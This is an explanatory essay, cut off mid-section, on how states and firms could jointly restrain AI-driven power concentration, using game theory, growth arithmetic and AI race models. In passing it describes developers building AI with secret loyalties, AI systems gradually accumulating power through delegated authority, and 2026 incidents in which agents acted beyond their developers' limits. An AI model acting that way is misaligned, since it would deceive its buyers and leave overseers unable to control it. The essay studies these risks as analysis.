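# How many states and firms can jointly limit AI-driven concentration of power

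## What is to be restrained, and why it takes many actors

Concentration of power, in the study of advanced AI, means that one state, firm, small group or AI system has gained so much capacity that all the others together can no longer constrain it. The world is not in that condition now. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers research charity 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Advanced AI might change this. Because no authority stands above states, preventing such concentration would take an agreement among many of them, and probably the firms that build the technology too.

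An AI developer with a better model could win more customers and earn more money. It could spend that money on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. More compute would let it build a better model and serve more customers, which would raise its revenue again. This is compounding growth, in which resources gained now increase the rate of further gains.

Some concentration is already visible. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company then agreed to rent an entire data centre that a competitor, xAI, had built for itself. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, tentatively estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling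 its computing power each year while the world total tripled. If two firms with a 20 percent share kept up that pace, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive. The firms' growth would have to slow as their share rose, because firms that already use most of the world's chips can grow only as fast as the chip industry does, and spending on that industry's output was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

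Even a firm with a large market share needs other people's cooperation, which limits its power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours worries that AI could remove that need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone running a project that large has to keep its workers at least somewhat willing. An AI workforce does not need to be persuaded. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes two ways a leader could use a temporary advantage to make itself hard to dislodge, by filing patents on an enormous scale or by shaping regulation in its own favour.

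Not every lead in AI is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe, and that one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail. Wide diffusion has risks too, because dangerous capabilities may be impossible to monitor once many actors hold them. Concentration could even improve safety, since a sole developer would feel less pressure to skimp on it. 80,000 Hours grants this but answers that the struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless. The aim is therefore to restrain leads that others can no longer correct, not all inequality in AI.

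### Three possible holders

A state could hold this concentrated power. A government far ahead in AI could dictate terms to other governments and escape its own citizens' control. Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes and not rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and one official commanded the automated forces, much of that need would disappear.

The actor to be restrained could also be a firm, or a few people inside one. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that this imbalance could let a large AI firm cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models during a dispute over taxes or content rules. A developer might also gain power covertly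 through what 80,000 Hours calls secret loyalties, by training systems that behave as their buyers intend while serving the developer's own ends, and then selling them to governments and armies.

Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute ended with the Pentagon designating the company a supply chain risk. Segal takes this as evidence that the balance between the two sides is unsettled. An agreement that covers only firms, or only states, may just shift power from one to the other.

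The last possibility is that AI systems themselves hold the power, because they own resources or exercise authority that people have delegated to them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people, and holds that it could in principle dominate all five forms of power it lists: economic, epistemic (control of data and information), narrative, authoritative and physical. It finds that AI's influence is so far mostly epistemic and narrative. This case is the most speculative, but it could happen without a machine revolt. Officials might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, and a treaty that counted each country's chips would not detect this.

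### Why a shared interest isn't enough

Nearly everyone, including most of today's powerful people, stands to lose if somebody else ends up in control. 80,000 Hours lists this among its reasons for optimism. It is a weaker reason than it looks, because restraining a leader is a collective action problem in which all would gain from a joint effort but each does better by leaving it to others.

Suppose two states, X and Y, could each help limit a leader by refusing to sell it parts for making chips. Each refusal gives both states security worth 3, but the state that refuses loses 4 through missed sales and retaliation. These numbers are invented. In the table, X's result comes first in each cell.

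| | Y refuses to sell | Y keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| X refuses to sell | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| X keeps selling | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Y refuses, X gets 2 by refusing too and 3 by selling. If Y sells, X gets −1 by refusing and 0 by selling. Selling is better for X either way, and the same holds for Y, so both sell and get 0 when they could have had 2. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

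The dilemma here arises because security against a dominant leader is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a state from it and one state's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's. This allows free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or enforcement without contributing a share.

Suppose instead that the leader can buy everything it needs from either state, so that one refusal achieves nothing, while two together give each state the full 6 in security. If both refuse, each still gets 2. A state that refuses alone now gets −4, and a state that keeps selling gets 0 whatever the other does. Each state therefore does best by matching the other's choice, so there are two equilibria, a good one in which both refuse and a bad one in which both sell. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts,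 while any of them can leave to chase a hare.

The obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt is doubt about whether the others will cooperate. If X puts the chance that Y will refuse at *p*, X's expected payoff from refusing is 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is greater than 0 only when *p* is above two thirds. X may therefore sensibly stay out of the agreement even if it wants the agreement and believes that Y does too.

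The terms an agreement needs depend on whether the actors face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, promises change nothing unless rewards or penalties back them. In a stag hunt, credible assurance may be enough, and the terms can provide it through an open commitment, a way to check it, and a clause that binds nobody until enough others have signed. Which game the actors face depends partly on whether the leader can replace whatever a holdout would withhold.

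### Balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing

International relations scholars have named several ways states respond to a rising power. Balancing means joining others against the strongest actor, though many writers also use the word for a state building up its own strength. Bandwagoning means siding with the strongest actor. In buck-passing, a diplomatic form of free riding, a state sees the threat but leaves another state to confront it.

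The balance-of-power theorist Kenneth Waltz expected states to join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threat more than to raw power, so they also consider how near the strong state is, what it could do to them and what it seems to intend. Very weak states often bandwagon, or side with the threatening state, because they have little to add to a coalition and nobody to protect them in the meantime.

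The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* sets out two AI options for middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with significant economies or a significant place in the AI supply chain. They can depend on Washington or Beijing for access to the best systems, but their patron may later use that dependence to press for concessions, as the United States did with Britain on trade and regulation. Building their own models is safer but probably too expensive for any one of them, hence the proposal to pool money and compute. According to the same paper, most middle powers are currently uninterested in joint regulation and would rather cooperate on development. Such cooperation is a kind of balancing that adds capacity on the weaker side without limiting the stronger one.

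The theory predicts resistance to a state that is becoming dominant, but it offers much less guidance on what happens once a state is dominant. After the Cold War, no military coalition formed against the United States, and one common explanation is that other states did not feel threatened by it. An AI leader that treats others well and offers useful products might likewise meet very little resistance while resistance could still work.

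### The actors in late 2026

The United States has far more AI compute than China, and both have far more than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the American share of global computing power to reach 80 percent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

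These shares depend heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. But they also rent computing power, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts remote access at roughly a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, when Washington issued a rule to curb it. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a Chinese academician's figures of 46 percent for the United States and 21 percent for China, but these cover computing capacity in general. A negotiator could defend any of these numbers, so the parties to a cap on shares would have to agree on how to count them before agreeing on a level.

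Private companies hold most American AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

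The owners of AI compute depend on chip suppliers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of total AI compute and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China and the United States therefore have leverage over each other, but not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. An actor with very little compute may still control something that the leader can't quickly replace, so Taiwan, or a maker of specialised equipment, can matter more to an agreement than its share of computing power suggests.

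The middle powers include the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia and the Gulf states. International bodies have almost no capacity of their own. They can offer a place to negotiate and perhaps inspectors whom rivals would accept, but even here countries are splitting into separate groups. Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony* mentions both a new China-led governance body and Pax Silica, a coalition formed to counter China's hold on critical minerals. The public also holds no chips, so its leverage comes from votes, labour and purchases, and automation threatens to weaken its leverage from labour.

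### Agreeing before the danger is plain

The main difficulty is that other states and firms have to agree on restraint while power is still dispersed, because only then can they refuse the leader something it needs. At that stage the danger is still a projection from current growth, but the drawbacks of restraint are immediate. Once the lead is obvious, the leader has less reason to accept terms and the others have less to bargain with.

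Waiting for better evidence may not help. 80,000 Hours expects that a leader would have reasons to hide its progress, that events could move faster than people can follow, and that people might come to rely on AI advisers whose advice favours the companies that built them. But the feared concentration of power might never happen. If automating AI research speeds progress only a little, laggards could keep up, and an early agreement would have restricted its members for no benefit. Loud warnings could even start the scramble they are meant to prevent, if each actor concludes that the others are about to grab power. These are good reasons to be careful about what an early agreement demands, but a late one may still be unenforceable.

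In a hypothetical example of the timing, six actors, A to F, together hold all the world's AI-relevant capacity. Each actor's capacity is a single number that combines chips, models, money and skilled people. None of the actors represents a real country or company.

| Actor | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity today (percent) | 40 | 25 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Growth per year (percent) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

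The single number is a simplification, since it leaves out the possibility that F makes a part nobody else can make. Today A holds 40 and the other five together hold 60. A year from now A's share is about 45 percent, and A still looks like just the largest of several actors. At unchanged rates, A passes the other five combined just before the end of the second year.

All five would prefer to see A limited, but F could free ride on the grounds that its 5 percent will hardly affect the outcome. A might offer D early access to its systems, and D might accept. C could see the danger and still wait for B to deal with it. The other four need B, because without it they hold 35 percent, less than A has alone. But if they succeed in holding A back, B is the actor best placed to take A's place.

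## Judging whether a lead will compound

Whether a leader's share of capacity keeps growing depends on how its growth rate compares with everyone else's. If two actors hold 60 and 40 units of capacity and both grow 30 percent a year, they will hold 78 and 52 after one year. The gap widens from 20 units to 26, but their shares stay at 60 and 40 percent as long as they grow at the same rate.

When actors grow at different rates, their shares of total capacity change. In the six-actor example, A's capacity multiplies by 1.6 each year and that of the other five by 1.3, so the ratio of A's capacity to the others' combined capacity rises by about 23 percent a year. A starts with two thirds of their combined capacity and draws level when (1.6/1.3)^*t* = 1.5, at *t* ≈ 1.95 years.

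| Years from now | A's capacity | The other five together | A's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 64 | 78 | 45 |
| 2 | 102.4 | 101.4 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 164 | 132 | 55 |
| 5 | 419 | 223 | 65 |

The date is sensitive to A's growth rate. If A grew 45 percent a year instead of 60, it would take 3.7 years to pass half. The example also doesn't explain why A grows faster. If the cause is a burst of investment that ends after a year, A's share stops rising at about 45 percent.

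A lead is harder to stop when it causes the leader to grow faster. Suppose an actor's size *Y* follows the law d*Y*/d*t* = 0.1*Y*², with time in years. Its growth rate is then 0.1*Y*, so an actor of size 1.5 starts by growing 15 percent a year and an actor of size 1 by growing 10 percent. Both rates rise as the actors grow, which makes the growth superexponential. The solution is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − 0.1*Y*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting size. After six years the larger actor has size 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15 and the smaller has size 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The larger actor's share of their combined size has risen from 60 to 86 percent, although both followed the same law.

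The smaller actor stays exactly three and a third years behind the larger one, which is the time it needs to reach the larger one's starting size. But both actors grow by more each year, so the same delay corresponds to an ever larger gap in size. The formula also gives the larger actor infinite size after six years and eight months, which is impossible, so it can describe only a phase of growth that ends when materials, energy or good ideas run short.

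### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applies this arithmetic to national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could, without attacking anyone, gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other countries.

Davidson's main premise is that AI will eventually do physical as well as mental work. With AI and robots, a country could turn extra output into extra workers much faster than it can today, and those workers would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much. But if it did, modest leads would become enormous. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's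 growth of 3 percent a year. If it were still 14 years ahead when output doubled every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead, and its economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Suppose the six actors followed the superexponential law above, scaled so that A has size 1 and the other five together have 1.5. If the five grew separately, A's share would rise from 40 to 55 percent in six years. If the five pooled everything, they would be the larger unit and A's share would fall to 14 percent.

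Davidson thinks the leader might still pass half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar multiplication would take the United States to about 70 percent. The comparison is loose, since Britain went from 1 percent to 8 percent over four centuries. A bloc could pass half sooner. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half if any one of them left.

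No country makes everything it needs, however. An American economy cut off from trade would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, already knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of total output would keep that share, and it could use the threat of a break to bargain for favourable terms, or separate gradually. This assumes that the break hurts everyone equally, but a leader that depended on foreign chips might lose much more than its suppliers.

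Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously, because followers can copy what the leader has to invent. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing effort, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of a system they rent, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to copy it. Firms in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to advise, say, German manufacturers, and German factories would build the new robots. To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that make its own country richer.

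A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal actors can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government could prevent parts of it from breaking away.

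He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend today's chip export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind. A coalition formed to counter a dominant actor could itself become dominant if it has more than half of world output.

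A single company would find it harder. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion. Davidson considered a company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. He thought this unlikely, but later raised his estimate because the company's AI might by then be much more capable than he had first assumed.

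Commenters on the essay argued that diffusion could fail even if nobody tried to block it. If the leader's AI systems made technical progress 100 times as fast as people do, its products would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had spent months working out how to make them. Spying would also become less useful, because few people would know the secrets and the leader could stop its AI systems from leaking them. Davidson replied that other countries would have capable AI of their own, or would rent the leader's, and that this would speed up copying as much as invention. Who is right depends on how soon others get comparable AI and how quickly the leader can build factories before then. Suppliers may also have some choice, since a firm like ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

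Even complete economic dominance might not give a leader a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. A sufficiently advanced leader might find a way to disable such weapons, but that is a further assumption.

### How much diffusion is enough

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses the argument about copying as a simple mathematical model. A follower advances at speed *a* through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader advances at a constant speed *v* that is at least *a*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, so copying limits the lead without eliminating it.

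Suppose that each month the leader gains 3 points of capability, the follower gains 1 point from its own research, and diffusion closes 10 percent of the gap. The gap settles at 20 points, which puts the follower about 6.7 months behind at the leader's pace. If the leader speeds up to 5 points a month, the gap doubles to 40 points, but the follower is still only 8 months behind. In this model, the lead keeps growing only if the leader keeps accelerating or the follower is losing its ability to copy.

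In Gan's calibration, the follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. It initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. Even if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. The numbers come from a published scenario rather than measurement, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate any real country's lag.

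### When sharing speeds everyone up

Diffusion reduces inequality between actors, but it can also make AI as a whole advance faster. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares two forces. Better AI makes AI research more productive, and further progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries. He defines a reproduction number for a single developer, χ*a*/σ, where *a* measures how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, approval and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if this number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

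With several developers, the model uses a matrix. Each diagonal entry records how strongly a developer's improvements feed its own later research, and the other entries record how much each developer gains from another's improvements. Improvements across the network amplify when the spectral radius, a single value calculated from the whole matrix, is above 1.

Suppose two identical actors each have an internal value of 0.8, so neither could sustain amplification alone. The overall value is then the internal value plus the transfer between them. Suppose also that development proceeds in rounds, and that the first actor makes an improvement worth 1 while the second makes none.

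| Transfer each way | Overall value | Gains after one round | Gains after two rounds | Total after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.65 and 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.73 and 0.48 | 1.21 |

Raising the transfer from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the amount by which the combined effect is multiplied each round from 0.9 to 1.1, above the runaway threshold of 1. It also reduces the difference between the actors after two rounds from 0.49 to 0.25. Sharing can therefore make the actors more equal while speeding all of them up, so an agreement that relies on it to prevent concentration may leave less time to make the technology safe.

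Burtsev's simulations show the same trade-off. In the closed case, three laboratories share little and the leader's internal value starts at exactly 1, so the gaps between them gradually widen. In the open case, all three have internal values below 1 but share a lot. The step from broad competence to far greater capability takes 6.1 years in the closed case and 2.8 years in the open one, even though the open case assumes a fifth less research effort. Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

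A value above 1 doesn't imply endless growth either, because research can get harder until the value falls below 1 again. Fast progress doesn't prove that the value is above 1, because more chips or more researchers speed up development without changing the balance between the two forces. A network just above 1 may also look ordinary for some time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate. It concludes from a rough calculation that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though the feedback appears to be strengthening.

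### What to watch

Five indicators bear on whether a real lead is compounding. None of them is sufficient alone, and two have no dependable public series.

| Indicator | Latest value | Sign of a compounding lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of open models | About 3 to 8 months, depending on the test | The lag grows on an unchanged test | A steady lag can hide a widening gap |
| Compute shares | OpenAI about 1.7 million chips and Google DeepMind 1.6 million, end of 2025 | One developer outgrows world supply year after year | Wide error ranges and missing chips |
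| Revenue | China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do | Extra revenue buys a rising share of compute | Investors or states can pay instead |
| AI's share of AI research | Feedback probably too weak to sustain itself | Each model speeds up work on its successor more than the last one did | A share of tasks is not a gain in speed |
| Gap between internal and released models | Only the developers know | The gap widens | Outsiders can't check it |

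**Lag of open models.** Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the time such models take to match an earlier closed model is a rough measure of diffusion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The cyber figure covers only one skill, so it doesn't show that the average lag kept growing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

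A separate assessment gives the cyber figure some support. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI safety institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in that field. As with compute shares, an agreement that used lag as a trigger would have to specify in advance how lag is measured. It should also record the gap in points on a capabilities index, because the same lag in months would represent more points if progress accelerated. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with 8 points on its index.

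The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that it could reach nine months for Chinese models, many of which are open, because of tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's outputs. These measures are a partial, deliberate version of the effort to block diffusion that Davidson thought a leader would need. But models from most large Western developers score between the leading model and the best Chinese one, so the leader's margin over its nearest competitor is much smaller than its margin over open models.

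No particular lead counts as safe. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of Chinese advantages in other areas influences policy more than benchmarks do. A government could therefore keep seeking a larger lead even if every indicator showed it already had a comfortable one.

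**Compute shares.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers use, which matters more here than who owns the chips. At the end of 2025, it estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.19 million Nvidia H100 chips and Google DeepMind 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is unclear which of them led.

Growth relative to supply better indicates whether a lead will compound than a share at one date does. OpenAI's yearly quadrupling stands out because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

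Data on national shares have a larger gap. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips and record the owner's home country, which may not be where the chips are. Smugglers may have brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of the country's total compute.

**Revenue** matters because it buys the next round of compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a much wider gap than their lag in capability would suggest. Revenue can mislead, however, because a developer can buy chips with investors' money before it has many customers, and a state programme may have no customers at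 all.

**AI's share of AI research.** AI could do a large share of the research without speeding it up by as much. If AI did half the tasks in a project instantly, while people did the other half one after another at the old pace, research would be at most twice as fast. Review, experiments and scarce chips could reduce the gain further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that more AI participation doesn't by itself show that improvement has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at other valuable work. A developer could therefore lead by a wide margin on those benchmarks and still gain little wider economic power.

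A more useful figure would be the time and resources needed for a fixed set of research tasks, with and without the latest model. If each new model reduced both by more than the last one, the feedback would be getting stronger. Developers could measure this, and an agreement could require them to report it.

A developer can use a better model for its own research before it sells that model to anyone. This would make the public indicators unreliable when they mattered most. The open-model lag compares released models, so it would miss a lead that stayed inside one company. Revenue might stagnate if the company moved chips from customers to research, and an outsider could mistake that for a slowdown. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that research had a larger share the year before. A sharp swing back towards research, with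 no new product to explain it, would be a reason to ask questions.

### Accumulation by AI systems themselves

AI systems could also accumulate power that no country or company intended to give them. The gradual disempowerment argument applies to both companies and governments, since either may respond less to people it no longer needs. Each handover of work or authority to AI can make sense by itself. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and an official who rejects good AI advice has to answer for the result. The changes can also reinforce one another. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to protect people's jobs, and people without jobs have less influence over the government.

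The growth arithmetic shows why this could be easy to miss. Suppose AI-run enterprises control 1 percent of all assets and their holdings grow 30 percent a year, while all other assets grow 5 percent. After ten years, these enterprises control about 8 percent. Even without theft or rebellion, they pass half after about 21.5 years.

The main objection to this argument is that control of assets in this sense isn't ownership. Shareholders could replace an AI manager, voters could change the law, and better AI might help both groups supervise. The gains might also go to a few human owners, which would be a more familiar kind of concentration. A lot depends on whether people can still take decisions back in practice. A ministry or company could test this by running an important function without its AI systems for a week.

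In the agent incidents of 2026, AI agents acted beyond the limits their developers had set. The incidents are evidence that control can fail. This matters for accumulation because an agent that keeps to its limits can't acquire resources against its developer's wishes. But they are much weaker evidence that AI systems are accumulating power. To do that, an agent would have to obtain money, computing power or access, keep it after people had noticed, and use it to obtain more. An agent that breaks into a system during a test can gain access and still be left with nothing once its developer shuts it down. The absence of such incidents wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems stay within the authority people have given them.

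## Working out whether the actors have reason to race or to hold back

An actor that can see a lead compounding can either race, developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, holding development to a speed that safeguards can match. Which is better for it depends on what the other actors do, and several formal models cover this choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the founding model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity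 between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little becomes more likely to win, but a win becomes more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, the two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as teams join or enmity grows. It rises with μ, because cutting corners gains a team little where ability varies a lot. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster, in percent:

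| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0 | 60 |
| Only its own | 33 | 67 |
| Everyone's | 42 | 67 |

More competitors usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. When μ, the importance of ability relative to risk-taking, is 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

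Knowing more about the teams' abilities also raises the danger in this model. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front, so the risk is always lowest when no team knows anything about ability. The model doesn't cover information about whether a rival is keeping a promise, which matters only when teams can respond to one another. Here they choose their safety once and can't respond. The result therefore doesn't show that an agreement should keep its members uninformed.

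### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Armstrong and his co-authors treat a disaster as no worse than victory by a bitterly hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows a disaster to be much worse. In its model, two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. A state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses runs no such risk.

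Whether actors race or hold back depends on four variables. The first is the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard. The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The third is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The fourth is technological uncertainty, or doubt about whether and how anyone can build such a system. In the formulas, this uncertainty makes the outcome depend less on capability. Different combinations of these variables produce four situations.

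| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect ruin |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Suppose the two states are equal, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about winning is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). According to the paper's formulas, a joint pause becomes stable once a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but joint racing also stays stable until the harm reaches 8.9 times. Between those thresholds both outcomes are stable, which makes the situation a stag hunt. Greater uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner both make restraint easier. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, while reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7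 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

A capability gap between two states can break a pause that equally capable states would keep. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 2, a level at which two equal states could both pause. If one state has a capability lead of 0.2, it wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, so it gains little by racing and chooses to pause. The laggard has a real chance of winning only if it races, and it races whatever the leader does. An agreement meant to restrain a leader may therefore also have to restrain the actors trailing it.

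Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly regard losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This is good evidence of concern, but weak evidence that any government thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit of winning the race, since a state can found an institute cheaply and keep racing.

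### Three regions of racing and pacing

Real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face no risk while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Above it, they share a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. The hazard can grow as the leading firm moves further beyond the threshold.

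Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A*ᵢ whose rival has capability *A*ⱼ earns exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ). Its profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. Under pacing, tied firms move along the safety threshold together at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader picks the best moment to wait for it.

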